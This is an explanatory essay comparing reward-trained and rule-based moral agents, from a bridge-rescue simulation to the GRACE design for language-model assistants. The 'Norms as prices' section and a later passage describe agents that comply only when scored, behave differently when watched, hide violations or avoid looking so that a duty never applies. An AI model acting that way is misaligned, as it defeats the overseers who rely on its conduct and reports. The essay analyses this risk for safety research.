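Dargasz doesn't explain why the second row has more rescues than episodes with someone in the water. Before the dangerous spot moved, the reason-based robot had made 536 rescues in 537 episodes with someone in the water, and had pushed 17 people into the water, all during conflicts. After the move, it kept heading for the old spot. It was using the right rules, but its rescue network had overfitted, much as the reward-trained robot had. Training a new rescue network for 7,000 episodes fixed the problem. The reward-trained robot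 needed a new weight and another 30,000 episodes.

When the standing person moved, the reason-based robot pushed 438 people off the right bridge without detecting a conflict. The robot still had the rule about people on the bridge, but its bridge guard had never encountered anyone standing there and didn't recognise the danger, so the robot wrongly treated these moves as permissible. Replacing only the guard stopped the pushes, but the delivery network kept directing the robot across the right bridge, and the robot often ended up wandering in the water.

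Dargasz had seen a similar problem in the original version of this world. A delivery network trained without the shield learned to cross the blocked bridge, and when she switched the shield on, the robot completed none of its 1,000 deliveries. When the shield was active during training, the robot learned to use the free bridge and completed all 1,000. Neufeld's Pac-Man agents also performed much better when they had been trained under the norms they later had to follow. A company can therefore replace modules separately only if it checks how they depend on one another.

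On a larger map of nine by nine fields, with three bridges and four people, the reason-based robot again delivered every package. It made 568 rescues in the 577 episodes in which somebody was in the water. It also pushed 40 people in, and conflicts were detected 40 times. The algorithm for finding the reward-trained robot's weight didn't finish within two hours, so the two robots again couldn't be compared. This is a serious limitation of that algorithm, but not of reward-based training in general, which engineers use on far larger problems.

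### What one grid world can show

A single small simulation can show that a design works at all and reveal faults that would matter anywhere. Dargasz's robot learned two rules and a ranking from corrections, worked out what it ought to do, and usually did it. But if a robot with the right rule can push people off a bridge because its guard has been exposed to only one arrangement, it would have many more chances to do so in a busy city.

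These results are not enough to show that one design is better than another. The thesis reports one trained robot of each kind per setting, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if Dargasz repeated the training. The people on the map follow fixed paths and don't step aside, call for help or notice the robot. The judge is a program, so the tests don't show whether people would give feedback the robot could use.

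Dargasz also built and trained the rescue network and the bridge guard before the robot had learned the corresponding rules. A correction about something unexpected, such as a dog in the water, could add a rule but not the ability to follow it. She envisages a robot that creates and trains a new network when it learns a new duty, but her prototype doesn't do this.

### The case for rewards

Rewards are a natural way to deal with chance and delay. A reward-trained agent can learn that waiting one step is harmless when swimmers have fifteen steps left, but risky when they may drown at any moment. It can also give up something now for a greater benefit later. A reason-based robot with a fixed ranking can't make such trades between its duties, although each of its networks can plan ahead for its own task.

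Reward-based training can also come with proofs. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' weight guarantees that a robot with an optimal policy never gives up any of its moral total to make a delivery. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to several moral values. The proofs don't show whether the rewards express the right values. At the bridge, one push cancels out one rescue because Dargasz gave them equal and opposite rewards, and the weight only ensures that both matter more than the package. The guarantee also assumes an optimal policy, which a trained network only approximates. But nobody has proved anything comparable about how well the reason-based robot carries out its duties.

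Another advantage of training by reward is that the designer doesn't have to define action types. The designer can reward events, such as somebody leaving the water, and the robot works out which moves bring them about. The reason-based robot needs labels, rules and action types, and Dargasz still had to write rewards to train its networks. However, the reason-based design doesn't require putting the duties on a common scale.

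It may be possible to get some of the benefits of both. Horty's default logic allows rules about priorities, so Dargasz suggests making the ranking depend on expected outcomes. Let δ₁ again be the rule to wait and δ₂ the rule to rescue, and let τ be a threshold:

- If some move that is safe for the person on the bridge has Q_rescue(s, a) > τ, then δ₂ < δ₁.
- Otherwise, δ₁ < δ₂.

The robot would then wait when it can probably still save the swimmer. With a discount of 0.9 and no randomness, a threshold of 0.4 would let it wait if it could still complete the rescue within nine moves. A judge could see this threshold and object to it, which is harder when the trade-off is implicit in the rewards. But the rescue network learned its estimates in the simulation, so using them could bring back the overfitting that Dargasz wanted to avoid.

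### Can a reward stand for a reason?

Knoks and Slavkovik examine which moral concepts the parts of a reinforcement-learning agent could correspond to. Policies can be right or wrong, for example, and actions can be good or bad. A reward comes in degrees, so it might represent the strength of a reason, or how good or bad an action is in some respect.

They find two problems with treating a reward as a reason. There are usually several reasons for and against an action, but a standard agent receives only one number. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, which seem to be more than numbers to add up. At the bridge, if we ignore discounting, an episode in which the robot pushes one person in and rescues another has a moral total of −1 + 1 = 0, the same as an episode in which nothing happens to anyone. The total doesn't preserve the facts that somebody would cite in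 an apology, such as the fact that the robot pushed a person in.

A separate moral reward at least provides a standard for calling a policy moral. Knoks and Slavkovik contrast such a reward with a Pac-Man agent by Noothigattu and colleagues, which switches between a policy that maximises points and one learned from demonstrations of good behaviour. The rewards inferred from the demonstrations mix game points with penalties for eating ghosts, so they don't represent morality alone. But a separate moral reward can still be absurd. In an example by Abel and colleagues, an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake three people a cake or to kill them, and the best policy is to ask first. If the answer is to kill them, the reward function makes killing them the right thing to do.

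Several rewards work better than one because each can represent a different kind of reason. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rank the agent's values from most to least important, and the agent maximises the first, then the second as far as the first allows, and so on. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the relative importance of two considerations usually depends on the context. Saving a child's life outweighs a dinner promise, but a promise can outweigh a small benefit to a child. They also object that the ranking includes the agent's own task as one of the moral values. The task can't come first, but it can rank above some of the other values, so the agent may sacrifice a moral value to complete it.

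The objection to a fixed ranking applies equally to Dargasz's robot, which ranks rescuing above waiting whatever the odds. A single number can also reflect context, because a reward depends on the state. For example, a designer can make the reward for a rescue smaller if the swimmer has a life jacket. But no one can tell from the number alone which considerations went into it.

Dargasz also objects that using rewards commits the designer to *consequentialism*, the view that only consequences determine what is right. Philosophers disagree about whether every moral theory can be restated in consequentialist terms. But a reward can depend on what the agent does as well as on the result. In Dargasz's simulation, the penalty applies when the robot pushes someone in, not when they fall in by themselves. Rewards can therefore reflect the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it, which many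 consequentialists reject.

### Norms as prices

Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) raise a different worry in *Norms at a Price*. They argue that reward-based training can ensure at most conditional compliance, meaning compliance when violations might be noticed. Baum and Jahn also support the reason-based approach and advised Dargasz on her thesis.

Suppose a judge watches the bridge by day and penalises every push, but nobody watches at night. One robot never pushes anyone, while another pushes people aside only at night, when it is in a hurry. Both receive the same rewards, so training does not favour the first.

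More generally, let L be the training objective, calculated from the episodes that somebody scores. If policies π and π′ produce the same distribution of behaviour in those episodes, then

L(π) = L(π′),

however differently they behave elsewhere. According to Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, the agent therefore learns a norm as a price that it may have to pay. If pushing past someone saves time worth 1 and costs 10 when the judge notices, a robot that maximises expected reward will push whenever the chance of being noticed is below 10%.

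This matters in practice if some of the agent's work goes unscored and the agent can tell better than chance which work that is. Both become more likely as agents work for longer on their own and become more capable. Some agents can also affect whether anyone is watching, for example by choosing which tools or channels to use. Developers may make the problem worse by repeatedly training away the failures they detect, since this leaves the undetected ones in place.

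Hidden tests may not solve this problem. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn point out that a test is still a scored episode, so the agent can learn to recognise it if anything distinguishes it from ordinary use. Their argument is weaker if the operator records every night and then draws lots to decide which recordings to score. Nothing the robot observes during the night can reveal the result of a later draw, so a large enough penalty would make pushing lower its expected reward every night. This only works for violations that show up in the recordings, and some agents may learn to hide theirs.

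The formal argument shows that training can't distinguish the two kinds of policy, but not that it produces the bad one. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn accept this. Which policy an agent learns depends on its architecture, its earlier training and the learning algorithm, and a tendency towards simple policies would favour the one that always complies. The evidence from language models is mixed. Some behave differently when they seem to be observed, and others show no such difference. Dargasz's experiments don't test the claim, because the simulator penalised every push during training and the robot had no cue that a push might go unpenalised.

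Baum, Binkytė and Jahn conclude that developers should make the most serious violations impossible rather than try to train agents not to choose them. They argue that even if someone could verify that an agent had good dispositions, relying on them would make the agent the final authority on its own conduct whenever nobody was watching. A shield avoids this because it removes the forbidden options whether or not the agent thinks anyone will notice.

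Dargasz's robot only partly meets this standard, since its shield relies on a learned bridge guard. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn accept learned components that interpret the situation, as long as those components aren't trained on the agent's task reward. The guard meets that condition, so its training didn't reward it for overlooking pushes that would speed up a delivery. Its mistakes should therefore not be biased towards the task, but they still led to 438 pushes.

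A shield also can't carry out a rescue, so for that duty the robot relies on its rescue network, which learned from rewards. If the network had learned to hurry only when someone was scoring it, the robot could correctly conclude that it had a duty to rescue someone and still arrive too late.

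## How can a language-model agent be bound by such reasons?

The delivery robot has two facts to recognise and six moves to choose from. An assistant built on a language model reads free text and can write almost anything in reply, so nobody can list its situations or its actions in advance. GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt) is an attempt to bind such an agent with the same kind of reasons. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, describe it as a design that can contain an agent of almost any type. At each step:

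1. A *moral module* works out which reasons apply and derives a set Φ of permissible action types.
2. A *decision-making module*, which contains the language model, proposes the act that best serves its task among those that fit Φ.
3. A *guard* compares the proposed act with Φ and blocks it if it doesn't fit.

A *moral advisor*, which can be a person, a committee or an existing body of norms, gives the same kind of correction as the moral judge at the bridge.

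### Why keep moral reasoning apart from the task?

Most agents have a single policy that handles both the task and the norms. Jahn and colleagues call this the *flattening problem* and list four drawbacks. Nobody can see the grounds for the agent's decisions. Norms that are only implicit in a policy tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. People affected by a decision can't point to a particular assumption and challenge it. And a tester has to check the whole policy, because it has no separate moral part. Another reason to separate the norms from the task is that, as Baum, Binkytė and Jahn argue, training may produce compliance only where somebody might notice.

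Jahn and colleagues think existing methods offer either norms that people can read or norms that can adapt, but not both. Constitutional AI trains a model on written principles, but the model's reasoning from them remains hidden. Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements, predicted such judgements accurately but had systematic biases. Hand-written rules, such as those of Neufeld's Pac-Man supervisor, are easy to read, but in their view somebody has to get them right in advance. This overstates the difference, since an engineer could also add rules to Neufeld's supervisor after a mistake, though GRACE provides a procedure for doing so.

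The points about challenging and testing the norms are the most convincing. An ethics committee can read three default rules and object to one, which it can't do with the weights of a neural network. Keeping the rules separate helps less in unfamiliar situations. Dargasz's robot had its rules in a separate module and still pushed people off a bridge when its guard failed to detect the danger.

Jahn and colleagues also argue that moral, legal and task-related "oughts" differ in kind, and that no single decision procedure can straightforwardly unify them. But the agent still has to choose one action, so GRACE puts every moral obligation before the task. Suppose a patient asks a therapy assistant not to talk about her family, although talking about them would help her most. A human therapist might wait and gently return to the subject. If her wish counts as a moral reason and successful therapy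 is only the task, the assistant has to follow the wish, however much the therapy suffers. A designer who wants to allow a trade-off has to enter the patient's recovery as a reason in the moral module too, which makes the line between morality and the task much less clear.

### Rules with variables

The bridge robot's rule *drowning* → *rescue* doesn't say whom to rescue. That is enough for one swimmer, but an assistant that protects private information needs to know which information. GRACE therefore uses rules with variables. Jahn and colleagues start their example with two:

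- δ₁: *private*(X) → *protect*(X) (if X is sensitive information, protect it)
- δ₂: *wish*(X) → *follow*(X) (if the patient expresses the wish X, follow it)

They rank wishes above privacy, so δ₁ < δ₂.

Filling in the variables is called *grounding*. The moral module extracts facts from the conversation and looks for values of X that make a rule's premise true. It adds a copy of the rule for each value it finds, and then applies Horty's definitions to the copies. For example, suppose a patient mentions her diagnosis and her employer and asks not to talk about her family. The module then has three grounded rules:

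- *private*(diagnosis) → *protect*(diagnosis)
- *private*(employer) → *protect*(employer)
- *wish*(no talk of family) → *follow*(no talk of family)

The copies inherit the ranking of the general rules, so the wish ranks above both privacy rules. Copies of the same rule are not ranked against each other, so if the patient later asks for help with a letter to her brother, her two wishes conflict and neither takes priority. The later wish presumably replaces the earlier one, but the moral module would have to detect that she has changed her mind and remove the earlier wish from its facts.

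A ranking of general rules can also apply to cases that nobody meant it to cover. Suppose the patient's husband uses the same assistant, and she asks what he said in his last session. His notes are private, but she has expressed a wish to see them, and wishes outrank privacy, so under this ranking the assistant ought to tell her. GRACE allows premises with several conditions, so an engineer can prevent this with a rule such as *private*(X) ∧ *about someone else*(X) → *protect*(X), ranked above δ₂.

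Grounding also increases the number of rules, since a long conversation may contain forty private details. The moral module would therefore need to compare rules in pairs, which is faster than testing every subset.

### The therapy assistant

Jahn and colleagues apply the two rules to an imaginary therapy assistant, adding that they don't mean to endorse hasty use of AI in psychotherapy. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The message reveals where he will be, which triggers δ₁ for his location, but it contains no request that would trigger δ₂. The only action type in Φ is therefore protecting the location. The assistant can't send help to the park without disclosing where he is, so it does nothing.

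The assistant could follow the privacy rule by keeping the location private and still talk to the patient or give him the number of a crisis line. But no rule requires it to help him in these ways.

The moral advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module first works out which part of the system was at fault. Reporting wasn't among the permitted types, so the fault lay in the reason theory. The module adds a third rule and ranks it above δ₁:

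- δ₃: *foreseeable*(X) → *report*(X) (if harm X is foreseeable, report it)

Looking for the source of the fault is an improvement on Dargasz's robot, whose judge kept correcting rules that were already right.

Later the assistant receives a similar message, but this patient also asks it not to intervene. The message triggers all three rules. An effective report would disclose the location and would also be an intervention, so reporting conflicts with both of the other duties, which are compatible with each other. The bridge robot detects conflicts by comparing first steps, whereas Jahn and colleagues simply state them. They leave the formal language for describing action types to future work, although the outcome depends on it. For example, if urging the patient to ring a friend doesn't count as intervening, the assistant can do something for him without going against his wish.

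If we take the conflicts as given, we can test the eight possible scenarios with the definitions the bridge robot uses. Rules δ₂ and δ₃ both outrank δ₁, and neither outranks the other. In every scenario, all three rules are triggered and δ₃ defeats δ₁.

| Scenario tested | Conflicted rules | Binding rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | None | δ₂ and δ₃ |
| δ₁ only | δ₃ | δ₂ |
| δ₂ only | δ₃ | δ₂ (proper) |
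| δ₃ only | δ₁ and δ₂ | δ₃ (proper) |
| δ₁ and δ₂ | δ₃ | δ₂ |
| δ₃ with one or both of the others | All | None |

There are two proper scenarios, {δ₂} and {δ₃}, so the assistant may either report the risk or follow the wish not to intervene. Jahn and colleagues reach the same result. The advisor has already taught the assistant to report foreseeable self-harm, but a request not to intervene is enough to make reporting optional.

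### The missing priority

Reporting is optional because nothing ranks δ₃ above δ₂. A correction ranks the new rule only above the rules triggered in the conversation the advisor criticised. The first patient had expressed no wish, so δ₂ wasn't triggered in that conversation.

What the assistant learns therefore depends on incidental details of that first conversation. If the patient had also asked the assistant to use his first name, which has no bearing on whether to report self-harm, that request would have triggered δ₂, and the same correction would have ranked reporting above all wishes. The assistant would then have had to report the second patient as well.

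A second correction could supply the missing priority, but only if the assistant stays silent and the advisor notices. Even then, the correction might not have the right effect. In the worked example, the moral module infers that the reason theory was at fault from the fact that reporting wasn't among the permitted types. In the second conversation reporting is among them, so the same test would attribute the fault to the language model and the guard, although both kept to what the moral module had permitted. Jahn and colleagues' general description suggests a better test. If an act fits a permitted type and the advisor still objects, the set of permitted types must have been wrong.

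Once the assistant has learned δ₂ < δ₃, the priority applies to every harm and every wish. If a patient says he plans to run a race on an injured knee and asks the assistant to tell nobody, the assistant could still report him. The advisor can limit this by giving a narrower reason from the start, such as that the harm was foreseeable *and* life-threatening.

Until somebody supplies the priority, the language model makes the choice. Jahn and colleagues suggest that it might base the choice on its therapeutic goal, how likely the patient is to hurt himself, and whether an intervention would succeed. This is better informed than the bridge robot's random draw, but it leaves a moral question to the module that was supposed to handle only the task. If the operator has trained the assistant to keep patients subscribing, it might not report him, because patients it reports tend to leave.

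Referring the conflict to a person would be safer. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that whoever deploys an agent should specify beforehand when it must hand a decision back to a human. The deployer could easily specify that it must do so when it finds two proper scenarios with incompatible duties. In a case of self-harm, the designers would also have to decide what the assistant does until somebody answers.

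### What the permitted types leave out

Suppose the assistant follows the second patient's wish and doesn't report. It could then keep his location private, but it has no obligation to. Protecting the location isn't in Φ, because δ₃ defeats δ₁ even in the scenario where the assistant doesn't accept δ₃. As far as its reasons go, the assistant may both not report and sell his location to an advertiser.

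This fault comes from Horty's preliminary definition of defeat and also affects the bridge robot. His revised definition corrects it. The reporting rule, δ₃, can now defeat δ₁ only if it is consistent with the rest of the scenario. But δ₃ is inconsistent with δ₂, and can't displace δ₂ because it doesn't outrank it. The proper scenarios are therefore {δ₁, δ₂} and {δ₃}, so the assistant must either respect the wish and keep the location private, or report.

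GRACE has no way to express this result, however, because the moral module passes on a single set of action types without saying which belong together. An act is acceptable if it fits *some* type in the set:

*a* is allowed if *a* fits at least one φ in Φ.

This test demands too little even when no duties conflict. In the case of the patient who mentioned her diagnosis and asked not to talk about her family, the assistant can easily do what both reasons require. Yet it may disclose her diagnosis as long as it avoids the subject of her family, because its act fits one of the permitted types. Each additional duty makes the test easier to pass. At the bridge, suppose the robot could reach a swimmer from the northern shore while someone was crossing. It would be allowed to wait and let the swimmer drown, because waiting is one of the two things it ought to do.

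The test is too strict when no reason applies. If a patient just says hello, Φ is empty and no act can fit a type in it, so the design, read literally, blocks every reply.

Requiring the act to fit *every* type in Φ would protect the diagnosis, but it would make the self-harm case impossible, because the assistant can't both report and refrain from intervening. The earlier design by Baum and colleagues picks one proper scenario and requires the robot to comply with all the rules in it. GRACE could adopt this requirement and still let the language model choose the scenario:

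*a* is allowed if, for at least one proper scenario S, *a* fits Conc(δ) for every rule δ in S.

The moral module would then have to pass on one group of action types for each proper scenario. With Horty's revised definition of defeat, the two tests compare as follows:

| Conversation | Fits some permitted type | Fits every type in one proper scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A greeting | Nothing is allowed | Anything is allowed |
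| A diagnosis, and a wish to avoid the subject of family | Protect the diagnosis or avoid the subject | Do both |
| A threat of self-harm, and a request not to intervene | Report, refrain from intervening, or merely keep the location private | Report, or refrain from intervening and keep the location private |

The last row shows that both changes are necessary. If Jahn and colleagues adopted the revised definition but kept the single set, protecting the location would become a third option that satisfies the test by itself. The assistant could then intervene clumsily, against the patient's wish and without helping him, as long as it didn't reveal where he was.

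As in the bridge case, the assistant would also have to stick to the scenario it had chosen. Otherwise it could call the emergency number and then hang up because the patient had asked it not to intervene.

### Harms that build up over many messages

Some harms appear only in a pattern of acts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence. It declines meetings when the slot is taken or the topic is peripheral, and each refusal is reasonable. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The group leader is committed to supervising them and would object if she saw the pattern.

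GRACE's moral module has a memory, so an engineer could handle this with a rule that applies once the agent has refused, say, three students in a week, but someone has to notice the pattern first. Baum, Kiener and colleagues therefore want people to regularly review what the agent has done and revise its reasons accordingly. This requires that people can state reasons together with their exceptions, compare the agent's conduct with those reasons, and change them without retraining the agent from scratch. Default rules are well suited to the first and third requirements. Baum, Kiener and colleagues cite GRACE as one possible direction but leave open whether any current design meets all three. If none does, they think developers should delay high-risk agents rather than relax the requirements.

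### Code without published tests

GRACE is a design with two proof-of-concept programs, which Dargasz released in January 2026. Rbama applies GRACE to reinforcement learning, and guardiance applies it to language models. Jahn and colleagues say the programs show that the approach is feasible, but they report no measurements. The therapy assistant is a worked example on paper.

They are developing a full open-source version and plan to test how much the moral reasoning slows the agent down and hurts its performance, how reliably the agent keeps to its norms in new situations, and whether real people can give it useful corrections. The conference proceedings version, published in July 2026, still describes these tests as future work, and no results had turned up by early December 2026.

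The closest available evidence comes from *Reading the Room*, an October 2026 study that gave language-model agents various modules for following norms. The norms were arbitrary conventions, such as inserting an emoji, replacing a word with an invented one or writing a set number of paragraphs. The study reports poor performance overall, even with leading models, and large differences between types of norm. These conventions have no exceptions or priorities to reason about, so the study provides little evidence about default logic. It does suggest that a designer can't assume a language model will follow norms reliably just because it has a separate module for them.

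## What if the agent misreads the facts or is unsure of them?

Correct rules lead to the right verdict only if the agent also has the facts right. The simulator gives the bridge robot its facts as labels, such as *bridge* and *drowning*, which are always correct. A deployed robot would have to infer the facts from camera images, and an assistant like GRACE would have to infer them from what people write before it could fill in the variables in its rules.

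### One false label and one missing label

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz's program assigns these labels from the true state of the map, even though it can limit how much of the map the robot observes. Labelling is also easier in the simulation because nobody there can swim, so everyone in the water is drowning. In a real river, some people swim for pleasure, and a robot that equated "in the water" with "drowning" would pull them out.

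Consider a robot that ranks rescuing (δ₂) above waiting (δ₁), and an error of each kind:

| What is happening | The robot's labels | Proper scenario | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone is on the bridge, and a jacket is floating beyond it | *bridge*, *drowning* | {δ₂} | Pushes the person off the bridge to reach the jacket |
| Someone is on the bridge, and someone else is drowning beyond it | *bridge* | {δ₁} | Waits while the swimmer drowns |

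In the first case, the false label triggers δ₂, which defeats δ₁. Correct labels would have triggered only δ₁. The reasoning is valid throughout. The ranking makes the error worse because a false label does more damage when it triggers a rule that outranks many others.

In the second case, nothing triggers δ₂, so its high rank has no effect. The robot would do the same if it only suspected that someone was drowning. A default rule applies only if its premise follows from the facts, so plain default logic treats "I don't know whether anyone is drowning" just like "nobody is drowning".

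The moral judge can't repair either error. By definition, the reason in a correction must be a label that holds in that state. If the labels came from the robot's own cameras, the judge couldn't cite a swimmer the robot had missed. Even without that restriction, a correction would change nothing, because the robot already has the right rules and ranking.

False labels can be common even with a good detector. Suppose a detector is right 99% of the time, whether or not anyone is drowning, and someone is drowning in one camera reading in a thousand. In a million readings, it will report 990 of the 1,000 drownings and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. Prediction and perception errors also caused most of the violations by Waldner and colleagues' robot arm.

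### Noticing what matters

A system that detects drowning people doesn't detect other facts that might matter. Graff (2024) argues that this limitation is a general obstacle to machines that make moral decisions. The argument draws on philosophers influenced by Aristotle, including John McDowell and Martha Nussbaum, who hold that acting well requires *moral sensitivity*, the skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally, and how. On their view, this skill is more like perception than inference, people acquire it through practice, and no finite set of rules captures it.

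Any rule has to refer to types of features that can recur, but some of what matters is unique, especially in relationships. Graff imagines a healthcare robot whose patient refuses his medicine. Whether it should tell his family depends on how clearly he is thinking and on what his family is like. An engineer could add the condition that the family is "appropriately concerned", but the robot would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show in many ways, such as their tone of voice and how often they visit.

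A neural network can learn features that nobody listed, but any finite set of examples can be generalised in many ways. If the patient must avoid gluten, the robot might learn to stop him from buying anything that looks like bread, even after gluten-free bread arrives in the shops. People usually generalise from moral examples in similar ways because they share a biology and an upbringing, part of what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a "form of life". They can also often tell from someone's response whether that person has understood a correction. Graff argues that we have only test results to judge a network by, and networks with excellent results have mistaken a picture of a panda for a gibbon after changes to the picture that were too small for people to notice.

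Graff accepts that a network could in principle behave as well as a good person, but argues that we couldn't reliably know this in advance. Graff's 2026 thesis, which also develops numeric default logic, likewise argues that we can't trust such systems across a wide range of situations, though they may be feasible in limited domains. A domain is suitable only if we can list nearly all the features that could matter and state without exceptions how they matter.

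Graff suggests, as a rough guide, looking for decisions that someone makes on behalf of the public and that shouldn't depend on personal discretion. Disaster triage may qualify, since most countries already use checklists or decision trees for it. Detecting benefit fraud probably doesn't qualify. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms instead of assessing cases individually.

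### Learned perception, corrections and narrow deployment

The best reply to Graff is to combine learned perception with explicit rules. Graff thinks such hybrids have both problems, since the rules still leave things out and the learned part may still generalise strangely. But the combination makes some errors easier to repair. In the bread example, the rule about gluten is correct and only the label is wrong. An engineer can retrain the detector, or let the robot read the list of ingredients, without changing the rule.

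Graff also says that we can't explain a mistake to a network as we would to a person, because its training labels show only that an act was wrong, or how wrong. That is out of date for language models, which accept corrections in words. A model's "I see your point" may be weaker evidence of understanding than a person's, but an operator can check whether the model applies the correction to new cases. This reduces Graff's worry but doesn't remove it, because the model could still fail in cases nobody thought to test. Corrections also come too late for the first person harmed, so they are a better safeguard against minor errors, such as unnecessary warnings about bread, than against serious ones, such as missing a swimmer.

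Graff recommends narrow deployment. A footbridge is a fairly good candidate, because the robot deals with strangers and the relevant facts are manageable, though there are many more than two. Graff also allows that self-driving cars might be worth having despite some wrong decisions if they save many lives. By the same standard, a robot that notices most drowning people could be worth having on a bridge with no lifeguard, provided that it doesn't push people off the bridge to save jackets.

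The argument is stronger against an assistant like GRACE, whose rules use labels such as "private" and "foreseeable harm". Applying these labels already takes moral judgement.

### How language models read norms

The wording of a norm can also mislead language models. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested whether words such as "must" and "should" affect what models count as an obligation. They used 445 sentences that described obligations and 445 that described everyday situations without any, and asked models whether each sentence was "deontic", with and without an added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to".

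GPT-4o classed 2% of the everyday sentences as deontic without these words and 98% with them. It recognised 6% of the real obligations when the words were absent and 99% when they were present. On average across models, "must" had the strongest effect on the everyday sentences (86% classed as deontic) and "have to" the weakest (64%).

People are influenced by these words too, but much less. The following ratings run from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation):

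| Sentences | Rated by | Without the added words | With the added words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real obligations | People | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Real obligations | GPT-4o | 0.30 | 4.95 |
| Everyday situations | People | 1.90 | 3.33 |
| Everyday situations | GPT-4o | 0.10 | 4.90 |

Part of the effect may come from the word "deontic" in the question, which can describe a sentence that uses the language of obligation even if no one has the obligation. Park and colleagues also count models' classification of "must not" sentences as deontic as part of the effect, but prohibitions are deontic. Still, the pattern persisted when they asked whether a sentence was an obligation, or whether it "mandates compliance in all cases".

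If agents share this bias, they would make both kinds of labelling error. The robot could wrongly treat a kiosk sign saying "You must try our ice cream" as an obligation, and could miss the real obligation created by a note saying "Children play on this path". Legal texts are probably safer, because drafters usually reserve "must" for duties. This may help explain why the models in Horner and colleagues' experiment never confused obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Park and colleagues reduced the bias by giving models labelled examples with the reasoning behind each answer. The models they tested date from 2024, so current ones may also do better.

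### Norms that depend on what the agent believes

Better perception would reduce an agent's uncertainty, but the agent also needs a way to act on the uncertainty that remains. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) lets norms refer to the agent's beliefs ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). B(c) means that the agent believes c, and ¬B(¬c) means that it considers c possible because it doesn't believe the opposite.

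In their example, a self-driving car should move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, but there may be a cyclist on its right. A designer could forbid moving right in either of two conditions:

- B(c): the car believes that a cyclist is there.
- ¬B(¬c): the car can't rule out a cyclist.

If the car is unsure, only the second condition forbids the move.

Each norm also has a weight, and the agent chooses the option with the smallest total weight of violations. If its beliefs leave several situations open, it assumes the worst of them. Suppose blocking the emergency vehicle has a weight of 1 and moving into a cyclist's path has a weight of 2. A car that can't rule out a cyclist stays put, because staying put violates a norm of weight 1 and moving right could violate one of weight 2. If there was in fact no cyclist, moving right would have been better, but the car still chose correctly given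 its beliefs.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two perspectives agree if the norms depend only on the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are correct. For instance, the car's duty to move right could apply only if the car believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist. A car that stays put because it is unsure then doesn't violate the duty, but it still blocks the emergency vehicle. The perspectives therefore agree partly because the duty is narrower. The result also depends on the agent having no false beliefs, so it doesn't solve the problem of the floating jacket.

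Norms that depend on an agent's beliefs can give it an incentive not to look. If the bridge robot has to rescue people only when it believes they are drowning, training it for fast delivery might teach it to point its cameras away from the water. Alcaraz's taxi similarly delayed a pickup until it could legally speed. A duty that applies whenever the robot can't rule out a drowning removes the incentive to look away, because the robot can't rule one out by not looking.

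### Obligations defined by expected value

Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, averages over the possible situations instead of assuming the worst. The resulting system, *deontic action model logic*, gives every possible outcome w a number f(w) for how desirable it is. If an action a leaves n outcomes possible as far as the agent knows, its *expected deontic value* is

E(a) = (1/n) Σ f(w),

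where the sum covers those n outcomes. The agent ought to do a if no available alternative has a higher value.

The standard test case is the Miners' Puzzle. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and both shafts are about to flood. As far as you know, the miners are equally likely to be in either. You can block one shaft, which saves all ten if they are in it and kills all ten if they aren't. If you block neither, the water divides and one miner dies. Blocking one shaft saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine, so you ought to block neither.

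Default rules give no such answer. With the rules "if they are in A, block A" and "if they are in B, block B", Horty's system triggers neither rule, because neither premise follows from what you know. Andersen and Rendsvig's system, which lets untriggered rules count, would presumably require you to block one shaft or the other, which risks all ten lives.

Under Cignarale's logic, an agent can also have a duty to share information. Suppose a patient needs one of two drugs. The first almost always works, except in patients with a certain allergy, and the second works 40% of the time for everyone. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, so the first drug has a value of 50 for her and the second 40, and she ought to give the first. Her colleague Bethany knows the patient is allergic. If Alice knew too, the first drug's value would fall to 0 and she ought to give the second, so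 Bethany ought to tell her. Similarly, a coastguard with a clear view of the river ought to tell the robot what is in the water.

### A 10% chance that someone is drowning

Suppose the robot has promised to deliver a parcel by midnight and the bridge is empty. Its camera shows something in the water that has a 10% chance of being a drowning person. If the robot goes to help, it will save anyone who is there, but the parcel will be late. For illustration, let a drowning have a weight of 100 and a late parcel a weight of 1.

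In default logic, rescue takes priority over the promise to deliver the parcel, but what the robot does depends on whether a 10% chance is enough for it to apply the label *drowning*. If it applies the label only above 50%, it delivers the parcel and ignores the possible swimmer.

Under Engesser and Ciabattoni's approach, the robot goes to help, because delivering could violate a norm of weight 100, while going to help violates one of weight 1. It would do so even if the chance that delivering violates the weightier norm were one in a million.

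Cignarale treats all possible situations as equally likely and leaves explicit probabilities to future work, so we can represent a 10% chance as one situation in ten. An outcome is worth 101 if nobody drowns and the parcel is on time, 100 if nobody drowns and the parcel is late, and 1 if someone drowns and the parcel is on time. Delivering has an expected value of (9 × 101 + 1)/10 = 91. Going to help is worth 100 in every situation, so the robot ought to go.

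| Chance of a drowning | Default logic with a 50% threshold | Smallest worst-case violation | Highest expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | Deliver | Help | Deliver |
| 10% | Deliver | Help | Help |
| 60% | Help | Help | Help |

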